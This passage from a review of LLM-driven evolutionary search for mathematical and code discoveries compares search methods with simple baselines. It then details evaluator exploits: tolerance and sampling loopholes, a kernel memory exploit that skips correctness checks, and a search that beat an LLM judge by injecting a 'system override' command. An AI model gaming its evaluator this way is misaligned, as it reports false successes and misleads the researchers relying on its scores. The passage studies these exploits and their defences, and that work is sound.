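The stronger evidence for a ceiling comes from changing the model while keeping the search loop the same. Random edits stalled after 50 million programs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed below a hand-made packing, and the cheap model missed the best Nikodym sets. These experiments show that some models fail where others succeed quickly at the budgets people actually use, though they can't rule out success with a vastly larger budget. On easier problems, a few times as many calls can make up for a weaker model.

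### What frontier models found by reasoning

Two of the best-known mathematical results of 2026 came from a different use of AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that, among *n* points in the plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model proved that, for infinitely many *n*, this number is at least $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ = 0.014 works.

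The model was designed for general-purpose reasoning, with no special training in mathematics and no surrounding system to search through proof strategies. OpenAI gave it a collection of Erdős problems, and it produced a complete proof of this one using advanced algebraic number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning.

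An evolutionary search that counted unit distances in finite sets of points would have had little chance of finding the new construction. Ignoring constant factors, $n^{0.014}$ reaches 2 only when *n* is about 3 × 10^21. At any size a computer could test, the construction might well score lower than an ordinary grid, in which case the search would discard it. More compute would not help without a different evaluator.

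The Jacobian conjecture looks more suitable for search, because a counterexample is a short formula that a computer can check at once. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials. If such a map never folds or flattens space near any point, in the sense that a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the conjecture says that the map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample from July 2026 sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

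$$\begin{aligned}
\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it cannot have an inverse because it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0).

Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, why brute force was unlikely to find the counterexample. For a map of this degree to have a constant Jacobian determinant, up to about 1,300 of the determinant's coefficients must vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A score that counted the vanishing coefficients would rate a counterexample no higher than the many ordinary invertible maps that also have a constant determinant.

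Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture using Claude Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) adds that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that Fable's work led to the counterexample. These accounts do not establish what tools Fable used or how many attempts it made. Tao's geometric explanation came afterwards, so it does not show how the model found the counterexample. The result is evidence of what a strong model can contribute, but the unit distance proof is stronger evidence that reasoning alone can be enough.

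Compute and selection also played a part in the unit distance result. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of problems, announced this success, and later measured how the success rate on the problem changed with the amount of compute used for reasoning. Unlike evolutionary program search, this method did not need an evaluator to score each partial step. The model explored and rejected ideas within its own reasoning.

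Such successes are still uncommon on a fixed set of problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models 113 mostly unsolved problems, and most models solved fewer than 10%. Two OpenAI models found three new results each. For some of the problems, a model must construct an object that beats a published record, and a program scores each answer. Researchers could use the same programs as evaluators for an evolutionary search and compare it with direct reasoning, using the same problems, model and budget.

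## Tests against plain sampling, replayed runs and parameter tuning

Developers of search systems often report discoveries without showing whether a much simpler procedure with the same model and budget would have made them too. Several groups ran that comparison in 2026, and one recorded whole runs to see which steps produced the gains. Their results weaken the case for elaborate evolutionary search methods, but building on earlier attempts still helps on some problems.

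### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. One is independent sampling, with 2,000 programs per problem.

The second, sequential sampling, works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, each prompt also includes three programs from the previous generation and their scores. The method picks these at random from the programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. After ten generations it starts over, and six rounds give 1,200 programs.

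Each method could spend $20 per problem on Gemini 2.5 models and used the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve mixed three of these models, while the simple methods used only the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers had no obvious motive to make ShinkaEvolve look bad, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and Gideoni did part of the work during an internship there. They also tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings, because it wasn't competitive when run with the defaults.

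The table shows six of the nine problems. Heilbronn's problem is to place points so that no three form a very small triangle.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
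| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn's problem, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five of the nine problems and lost on two. It beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four. On the other two problems, all three methods reached the same value. So ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery added little beyond showing the model some earlier programs, as sequential sampling does. The evidence that independent sampling is as good as ShinkaEvolve is weaker.

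Sequential sampling may also involve more selection than its design suggests, because the model sees the scores of the three programs and can build on the best one and ignore the others.

All these counts rest on one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running the three methods cost more than $70 a problem. Scores vary a lot between runs. Oved and colleagues calculated from forty recorded OpenEvolve runs on the 26-circle problem that the average run scored 2.547 and the best scored 2.623. The differences in the table are often smaller than that gap, so a second ShinkaEvolve run could have changed several of the counts.

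AlphaEvolve is far ahead on the kissing number, but evolution alone can't explain its lead, because ShinkaEvolve also evolves programs and did worse than independent sampling. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much higher, and its users supplied more expert knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues also stopped every program after five minutes. Methods that seem equally good on a $20 budget can therefore all fall far short of what a larger effort would find.

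The simple methods did well outside mathematics too. ALE-Bench is built from AtCoder programming contests in which entrants write heuristics for hard optimization problems. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten ALE-Bench contests. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a search system designed for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. Nearly every first attempt at these competitions crashed, so the researchers had to add a step in which the model repaired its code.

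### Hints and formulations

Gideoni and colleagues gave every method the same prompts because hints can change the result. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt states the best known score, stresses that the optimization routine is important, and names suitable SciPy methods. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. This is weak evidence, because if the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded anyway, those four would include all three runs with hints 20% of the time. But it fits the OpenEvolve run described earlier, which made most of its progress after the developer suggested optimization techniques.

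The simple methods scored lower with the same hints from ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the minimal prompt. Independent sampling reached 2.626 and sequential sampling 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes particular to ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling did benefit when the prompt included a function that computes the best radii exactly, and 1,000 samples were then enough to match ShinkaEvolve's packing.

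Changing the problem itself had a clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function *f* and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves. Let *A*(*f*) be the distance from zero beyond which *f* is never negative. For a certain class of functions,

$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C,$$

and the problem is to find the largest constant *C* for which this is always true. Any function in the class gives an upper bound on *C*. The searches used functions of the form

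$$f(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right)e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials called Hermite polynomials. Each of these functions equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is just $A(f)^2$. The search has to choose the coefficients $\alpha_n$ so that *f* stops being negative as close to zero as possible.

AlphaEvolve's version of the problem had four terms in the sum, for which mathematicians had already reached a bound of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.3521, as did all three methods with $20 each. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With another $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had. The result isn't necessarily a new record, since other mathematicians had already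 beaten the construction that AlphaEvolve refined.

A worse formulation also limited every method equally. When the researchers restricted the function in Erdős's minimum overlap problem to 10 steps, all three methods stopped at 0.3824, compared with the usual 0.381. They also capped the radii in circle packing at 0.1 and report that every method reached 2.514. That figure is probably a misprint for 2.541, the score of the hand-made 5 × 5 grid, whose radii stay within the cap.

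These experiments support the prediction that people can improve a search by posing the problem differently. They are less informative about search methods, because any reasonable method can solve a problem with only a few coefficients. Methods that perform equally well on such a problem might not do so on one that takes many steps to reach a good solution.

### Choosing agent designs with noisy scores

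Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches whose candidate programs are agent designs. Each design makes up to ten calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and combines the replies to answer a question from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The searches scored each design by running it three times on the 30 questions from 2024, and the researchers then tested the winning designs on the 2025 questions.

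Every search picked a design that did worse on the 2025 questions than majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer from several attempts at a question. Accuracy dropped by more than 10% from one year to the next for the winning designs and by about 5% for majority voting, so harder questions can explain only part of the winning designs' drop.

Much of the rest came from selecting designs with lucky scores. The researchers estimated that reducing the standard deviation of measured accuracy to half a percentage point would take at least 60 runs through the questions. With three runs, the standard deviation is therefore about 2.2 points. If 50 designs were equally good, the highest score would overstate that design's accuracy by about 5 points. This is the mild form of Goodhart's law, with roughly normal errors.

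When the researchers ran the winning designs ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's design and the one from independent sampling performed indistinguishably. The researchers then ran the best-scoring fifth of the independently sampled designs more often before choosing among them, and the chosen design was about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. More accurate evaluation improved the result without any change to how the model proposed designs.

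### Inside 121 recorded runs

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program, prompt and score from 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used five models and four open systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA). The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems and ten AtCoder contests.

The researchers traced each run's best program back through its parents to the starting program. The median chain had six steps on mathematics and four on the contests, so most of the roughly 100 programs in a run were not ancestors of the best one. Some of the others may still have helped as examples in prompts. In the median run, the best program appeared about three-quarters of the way through on mathematics and halfway through on the contests.

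A language model then labelled every edit by type. The most common type was a change to numerical settings. The types most likely to raise the score were rarer, such as making the code faster or replacing a core part of the algorithm. Adding an external library had the strongest association with improvement, with odds 3.6 times as high. This is consistent with the circle packing result, where the call to SciPy produced most of the gain. However, the figure is uncertain because it is based on 104 edits, and this was the one label on which the language model failed a comparison with a human's labels.

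About 30% of the lines added during a run repeated lines that the same lineage had previously deleted. In one run, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again. The 30% overstates exact repetition because, according to an appendix, it also counts lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. Some repetition is useful, since restoring a deleted line may undo a mistake. The repetition rate rose during 118 of the 121 runs, but some increase is expected because the stock of deleted lines keeps growing.

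Pelleriti and colleagues also replayed 36 moments at which a run had reached a new best score. For each one, they gave a model the original prompt ten times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original program, and in the median case they reached 76% of its score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain in score is broadly reproducible even though the program is not.

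The 76% doesn't establish this, because it compares total scores instead of gains. In circle packing, the hand-made grid scores 96% of the record, so a program that scores 76% could be far worse than the parent it was supposed to improve. The researchers describe one case that reached 96% of the new score as a return to the parent. The replays are just as consistent with breakthroughs being lucky draws. A search can still benefit from lucky draws, because the database keeps each one and the model never has to repeat it.

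### Tuning one program instead

Since so many edits change numbers, Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much an ordinary tuning method could achieve. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick up to eight adjustable constants in each and set a sensible range for every constant. A Bayesian optimizer then tried 24 combinations of values, leaving the rest of the program fixed. It chose the first eight combinations at random and the other 16 using a statistical model of the results so far.

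Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs and left eight unchanged. For the other six, even the best of the 24 trials scored lower than the original settings. The researchers also compared the tuned scores of 15 programs with the best score of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. On one triangle problem, 100 iterations of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program from the same run raised its score to 0.886.

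Late in these runs, the language model was often doing work that a standard optimizer does better with a couple of dozen trials. Magellan's compiler search also benefited when a conventional tuner set the constants and left the rest to the model. But the experiment with these runs doesn't show that tuning could replace the whole search. The tuned programs came from the middle of a run, after the model had already changed their structure, and the optimizer could only adjust their constants. A stronger test would also tune the starting program and measure how much of the run's total gain that achieves.

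### Public and private contest scores

The AtCoder contests have public test cases, which the searches used for scoring, and private ones for the final judgement. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 runs on the private cases, all of which had improved their public scores. The private score was higher than the starting program's in nine runs, lower in nine and the same in 12. Only three of the falls exceeded 200 rating points.

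Some differences were very large, however, and they did not consistently favor either system. In one contest, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. In another, OpenEvolve lost 1,995 while ShinkaEvolve's score stayed the same. A rising public score was therefore a poor guide to whether a run had produced a better program, as Goodhart's law predicts when the evaluator covers too few cases.

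### The Little Scientist

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA at short patterns called motifs. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents built on the model GLM-4.7 write programs that discover motifs. The agents had to write down a hypothesis and a prediction, test their code, and explain any mismatch with the prediction. One resulting program scored 0.842 on an accuracy measure on 132 data sets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool.

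Smith then tested whether the method was responsible for the results. He compared ten versions of the loop with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model. He ran each version ten times, with 15 scored iterations per run. Each attempt was a whole agent session that used about a million tokens, but the agent never saw a score.

Seven of the ten loops failed to beat independent attempts. The full scientific procedure did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The simplest loop, whose prompt contained only the problem, the evaluator's interface, a baseline program and the last attempt, clearly did best. It averaged 0.89 on the evaluator's score, compared with about 0.85 for the best of 15 independent attempts.

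That advantage disappeared on held-out data for 53 transcription factors. The simple loop's best program scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt 0.876. OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve both reached 0.862, and ShinkaEvolve about 0.855. One run of a modified CodeEvolve reached 0.882, the highest score in the study, but further runs did not repeat it. These are the best held-out scores Smith found among many saved programs. Someone choosing by evaluator score could have picked a much worse program.

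In one run, the evaluator's score kept rising while the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699. Goodhart's law predicts this rise and decline when the evaluator is flawed. The evolutionary systems' final programs had nearly perfect evaluator scores, but they reached at most 0.60 on held-out data or found no motifs. Held-out performance also declined without iteration. In one of the two pools of independent attempts, choosing the top scorer from more attempts gave a program that did worse on held-out data.

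Smith concludes that such agents only sample, select and remix what training has already given them. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task and one model. The simple loop optimized the evaluator's score better than sampling did, as the theory of retained progress predicts, but the score stopped tracking the real goal.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A prompt that includes earlier programs uses more tokens than one that contains only the task, so comparing evolution with independent sampling at equal numbers of programs gives evolution extra compute. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference on five tasks with three evolutionary systems and GPT-5 mini. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample.

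At equal token cost, and with evaluator exploits removed, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23–28% in the other three, all on Heilbronn's problem. Oved and colleagues think that repeatedly editing a good program keeps improving the results on that problem, while on the others a fresh answer is almost as good.

These percentages make some differences look smaller than they are. On circle packing, two of the evolutionary systems led independent sampling by 4%, which is about the difference between the record of 2.636 and a score of 2.53. Independent sampling with GPT-5 mini therefore reached only about the level of the hand-made grid. Gideoni and colleagues got 2.632 from independent sampling with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so whether this problem needs evolution seems to depend on the model.

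The margin also varied by model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on three computer-systems tasks. On one of these, planning data transfers between clouds, evolution led by 53–59%, although the two approaches had been nearly equal with GPT-5 mini.

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of building on earlier attempts from the effects of the other parts of evolutionary search. They gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about $4, for each of 40 AtCoder contests. In independent refinement, the model writes a program, revises it over six turns using the results of public tests, and then starts again from scratch. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, usually starts each new attempt from the best program so far. They also tested ShinkaEvolve, using their own adaptation of it.

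| Method | Programs tested per contest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted | 27 | 1,402 |
| One continuous chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

Independent refinement beat independent sampling by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158. Starting refinement from the best program brought no clear further gain. In a separate set of runs, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below both refinement methods. ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because examples from its database filled almost half of each prompt. This does not fully explain its lower score, since it still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve when given twice the tokens.

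Xu and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, which makes the contest result more convincing, but the gain over sampling was less clear elsewhere. It was 78 points with GPT-5.2 and too small to distinguish from noise with Gemini 3 Flash. On ten newer contests with Claude, independent sampling did slightly better than independent refinement. Results from a $4 budget are also weak evidence about searches that run for days.

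Two other studies found better results from keeping earlier progress. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, had a model improve prompts and short Python functions in at most 12 evaluations. Editing the best version so far, rather than always editing the original, raised held-out accuracy by an average of 0.238 over seven tasks. Giving the model a summary of every failure did not make up for starting from the original each time.

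Once a version handles some cases correctly, they drop off the list of failures and the model sees new ones, much as each dial on Simon's safe clicks when it reaches the right setting. The advantage comes partly from the choice of tasks, though. Yang and Shi acknowledge that most of the tasks have hidden rules that a model can learn only from feedback, which favours methods that collect rules over several rounds.

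*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a more practical test, on control programs for mobile networks. Each search used 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the researchers ran every version ten times. Evolution kept improving as it used more proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. Because the comparison matched only the number of proposals, the evolutionary runs may have used more tokens.

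### What short lineages imply

The derivation for retained progress predicted a huge advantage for a loop that builds on its gains, but on many tasks the measured advantage is small or absent. The lineages were only four to six steps long, which helps explain the difference.

Suppose a good program takes *k* steps, each with probability *p* per attempt, and a proposal in the loop costs *c* times as much as an independent sample. Dividing the expected cost of sampling by that of the loop gives

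$$\frac{1/p^k}{c\,k/p} = \frac{1}{c\,k\,p^{\,k-1}}.$$

With *c* = 6 and *k* = 4, the loop takes less compute than plain sampling only if *p* is below about 0.35. With *k* = 6, the limit is about 0.49. Plain sampling is therefore better for a strong model that usually gets each step right. If *p* is 1/100, however, plain sampling takes about 40,000 times as much compute as even a four-step loop, so a short lineage doesn't by itself make the loop useless.

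The recorded runs allow a rough estimate of *p*. The median run took six steps in about 75 iterations on mathematics and four steps in about 50 on the contests, or about one step every 12 proposals. If a single fresh answer had to make all the same steps, each with an independent probability of 1/12, independent sampling would need about 21,000 attempts for four steps and three million for six. Yet in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, independent sampling came close to ShinkaEvolve with 2,000 samples on several mathematical problems, and beat it with 50 on most of the contests.

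The estimate is crude because the studies used different models and starting programs, and a search also uses some proposals on other branches. But the mismatch is so large that the steps in a lineage probably don't all have to be found independently. A capable model can write a program that includes several of the improvements at once, or reach the same score in a different way. Some of the recorded steps only changed constants, and a fresh program might not need those changes.

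This also helps explain the results from Xu and colleagues. If most of the available gain takes only a few revisions, six turns are enough to achieve it, and starting over may help more than editing the best program again.

### AlphaEvolve's "no evolution" test

In the ablation by Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve did significantly worse without evolution. The conditions were very different from those in the newer studies, so the findings don't contradict each other.

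AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication task is close to ideal for a search that builds on earlier programs. Small improvements raise the score, and one published set of changes took 15 mutations, more than twice the median lineage length for mathematics in the runs Pelleriti and colleagues recorded. The GPU kernel experiment with TTT-Discover also showed a clear gain from building on earlier programs.

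The original AlphaEvolve also used an older model, Gemini 2.0, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 with some reasoning before each answer. A model that makes several improvements in one attempt leaves fewer for the evolutionary loop to find. If this explains the difference in results, evolution should help less on a given problem as base models improve, but researchers should still find large gains from it on problems that are hard for the newer models.

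Budget may also be part of the explanation, since a search that stops at $20 may end before a long lineage of programs produces gains. Gideoni and colleagues doubt that budget matters much, citing later work on formal proofs that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment, where a very simple evolutionary method was competitive with AlphaEvolve. But that method still built on earlier programs, so its result is better evidence against the need for complicated machinery than against the need for evolution.

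AlphaEvolve's test also leaves out short rounds of revision with fresh starts, the method that did best in the contest study. The test therefore can't separate the value of a few successive edits from that of a large program database with islands. Novikov and colleagues could settle this by running both methods on the matrix task with AlphaEvolve's full budget.

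## When the search exploits its evaluator

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well by taking advantage of a flaw in the evaluator, without solving the intended problem. Researchers have found exploits in mathematics, GPU code, processor design and quantum computing. Comparisons between search methods assume that a higher score means a better program, which is false when an exploit has the top score. Oved and colleagues, for example, had to remove exploits before they could compare evolution with independent sampling.

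### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

In their survey of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues noticed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited evaluators that checked a condition only in part. For instance, a problem may require a function that is never negative, but a computer cannot test infinitely many points. If the evaluator tests only a finite list, the search can find functions that are negative between the tested points.

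In an invented example, the evaluator tests the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

$$f(x) = 0.2 + \cos(20\pi x)$$

equals 1.2 at every one of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them it falls to −0.8. If negative values help the score, selection will favour functions like this one. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a faster wave can pass that test too. AlphaEvolve's use of errors in numerical integration, on the first problem the team tried, was an exploit of the same family.

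Language models were poor evaluators. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to solve a logic puzzle by questioning characters who might lie, all played by a cheap language model. It earned a perfect score by attacking the evaluator instead of solving the puzzle. Its winning question announced a system override and ordered the model to tell the truth from then on.

Other evaluators worked as written but left out a requirement. Georgiev and colleagues report that the search sometimes drifted towards stable, trivial solutions they wanted to avoid. A hypothetical evaluator that scored point sets only on how few isosceles triangles they contain would give its best score to the empty set.

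A milder case involved Nikodym sets. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a complicated published construction in code. After a few hundred rounds, it had reproduced the construction and slightly improved on it, using tricks that happen to work well for small primes. The resulting sets were valid, but the improvement was not evidence of a better construction for large primes.

### How a tolerance lets a false solution through

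Computers round decimals, so evaluators often accept two numbers as equal if they are very close. The survey team's evaluator did this in a search for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which made the distances between those corners so small that the evaluator counted them as equal.

The same trick works on a simpler problem. Four points in a plane can't all be the same distance from one another. Suppose an evaluator nevertheless looks for such points, and accepts any four whose distances differ by less than 0.001. A square with sides of length 1 fails, because its diagonals are about 1.414 long and the difference is 0.414. Now shrink the square:

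| Side | Diagonal | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414214 | 0.414214 | rejected |
| 0.1 | 0.141421 | 0.041421 | rejected |
| 0.01 | 0.014142 | 0.004142 | rejected |
| 0.001 | 0.001414 | 0.000414 | accepted |

An equality test in exact arithmetic rejects this false solution. If the coordinates of the smallest square are whole numbers of thousandths, its squared distances are exactly 1 and 2 millionths, which are unequal. The evaluator could also require every distance to be at least 1. Among any four points in a plane, the largest distance is at least √2 times the smallest, so the difference between them could then never fall below 0.414.

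Tolerances also matter when researchers compare records. If a circle-packing evaluator lets circles overlap by one millionth, every radius can grow by half a millionth, which adds 0.000013 to the sum of the radii for 26 circles. That is more than the 0.000007 difference between AlphaEvolve's later score and FrugalEvo's 55-cent result.

### Fast code that skips the work

Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, published the best-known case. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. The company reported that the kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside programmers tested some of them and found that one kernel with an enormous reported speedup was about three times slower than the code it replaced.

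Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the evaluation code and said it would revise its paper and results.

A memory exploit can be very simple. Suppose a test first runs trusted code, which leaves the correct answer in memory, and then releases that memory for reuse. If the kernel under test then allocates its output in the same block, the correct answer is already there. The kernel can return without calculating anything and still pass the check, in almost no time.

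Coding agents that speed up whole programs produced similar results in 2026. In one audited case, a measured 493-fold speedup fell to 13-fold once the auditors accounted for a shortcut that depended on the benchmark's conditions. An exploit can therefore exaggerate a real improvement, which makes it harder to notice than an exploit in a program that does nothing useful.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a trick is an exploit. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, used agents to design prefetchers for processor caches. They followed the rules of a design championship, which don't let a prefetcher change how the cache chooses what to discard. The agents got around this rule with a prefetcher that requests data already in the cache. The simulator treats the request as a recent use, so the cache keeps that data longer.

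Kon and colleagues present this as good engineering, and it may be. The prefetcher follows the rules as written and makes the simulated processor faster. Whether it would help a real chip depends partly on whether the chip treats such requests as the simulator does. ArchAgent's policy that exploited a simulator flaw was a clearer failure, because no real processor would have that flaw.

### Why exploits need no intent

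The search can produce what looks like cheating without any intent to deceive by the model, as the shrinking square shows. Suppose the evaluator gives partial credit for distances that are nearly equal, as a graded score should. Each edit that shrinks the square then improves the score, and the database keeps the result. The model could propose each edit only as a change of scale, and selection would still lead to the false solution.

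An exploit can also begin as an ordinary bug. If a faulty program scores higher than every correct one, the search will favour it as a parent and keep refining it. Random edits could start the same process, so an honest model is not a sufficient safeguard. However, a model that recognizes a flaw in the evaluator and looks for ways to use it could reach an exploit much sooner.

### Budget and model strength

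A longer search has more chances to stumble on a flaw. If each proposal has a small, independent probability *q* of containing an exploit, the probability of at least one among *N* proposals is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

With *q* = 1/1,000, this probability is about 10% after 100 proposals, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. A flaw that never appeared in a short trial could dominate a full run. These figures assume that *q* stays constant, but it may rise as the search builds partial exploits or runs out of legitimate improvements.

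No published study appears to have measured how the rate of exploits changes with the search budget or the strength of the base model. Smith's run, in which the evaluator's score kept rising while performance on held-out data collapsed, fits the expectation about budget, but it is one run on one task. Exploits have occurred with both the older models in the AlphaEvolve survey and the much stronger ones of late 2026. Better models therefore haven't eliminated exploits, but these cases can't establish a trend because the tasks and evaluators differed.

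Theory also doesn't predict whether a stronger model will exploit its evaluator more or less often. A stronger model should understand the evaluator's weaknesses better. But it should also find good legitimate solutions sooner, which leaves less to gain from an exploit, and it may follow an instruction not to use loopholes. Researchers could test this by planting a known flaw in an evaluator, running the same search with several models and budgets, and counting how many runs find the flaw.

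### Stricter evaluators and their limits

Interval arithmetic is a good way to check the gaps between test points. The evaluator calculates with ranges of values and gets lower and upper bounds on the result. For example, when *x* is between 0 and 1, so is *x*², so *x*² − *x* + 0.5 must be between −0.5 and 1.5. That range is too wide to rule out negative values. If the evaluator divides the range of *x* into quarters and repeats the calculation on each, the lower bounds become 0.25, 0.0625, 0 and 0.0625. The function is therefore never negative for *x* between 0 and 1.

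The wave from the earlier example would fail this test no matter how finely the evaluator divided the range. The test takes more computation, though, and it may reject some valid functions if the evaluator divides the range too coarsely.

For problems that are hard to check exactly, the evaluator can be designed to score only what it can prove, so that a score may be too low but not too high. The survey team did this for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program could describe the sofa's movement by its positions at a list of moments, but an evaluator that checked only those positions could miss the sofa passing through a wall between them. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible sofa and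 found new designs for a three-dimensional version.

Held-out tests catch programs that do well only on the cases used in the search, as they did for the AtCoder contests. They are much less useful against a flaw that both sets of tests share. For example, if both leave the correct answer in memory, a kernel that reads it from there will pass on new inputs too.

Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to test. It works best on short programs, such as Google's scheduling rule, and worst on the long ones that many searches produce. It also tends to come late. If people read only the winning program and it turns out to be an exploit, the search may have spent most of its budget refining it. Reading the leading programs during the run takes more human time but lets researchers repair the evaluator sooner.

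### Quantum programs with machine-checked proofs

Formal proof is the strictest remedy so far. It matters more in quantum computing than in most fields, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs, and the machines that could run the large ones do not exist yet. An evaluator therefore cannot score the most interesting candidates by running them.

In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google, had agents prove their programs correct instead. The researchers write a specification in Lean that defines the task and states one theorem about correctness and one about cost, with blanks for the program, its cost and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents fill in the blanks, and Lean checks every step. The system has no fixed evolutionary loop, but a shared wiki stores the best verified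 program for each task, and new teams can start from it.

For four of the five tasks, the cost is the number of qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) multiplied by the number of T gates, operations that are expensive on error-corrected quantum computers. The agents reduced it in every case:

| Task | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
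| Slowing of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion in a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energies in an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The largest reduction, for arcsine, depended least on formal proof. The agents first used a restricted set of operations that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. This alone reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than the earlier figure. Lifting the restriction and relying on proofs reduced it by another 11%. The three scientific simulations are better evidence for the method because testing could not have shown that those programs were correct.

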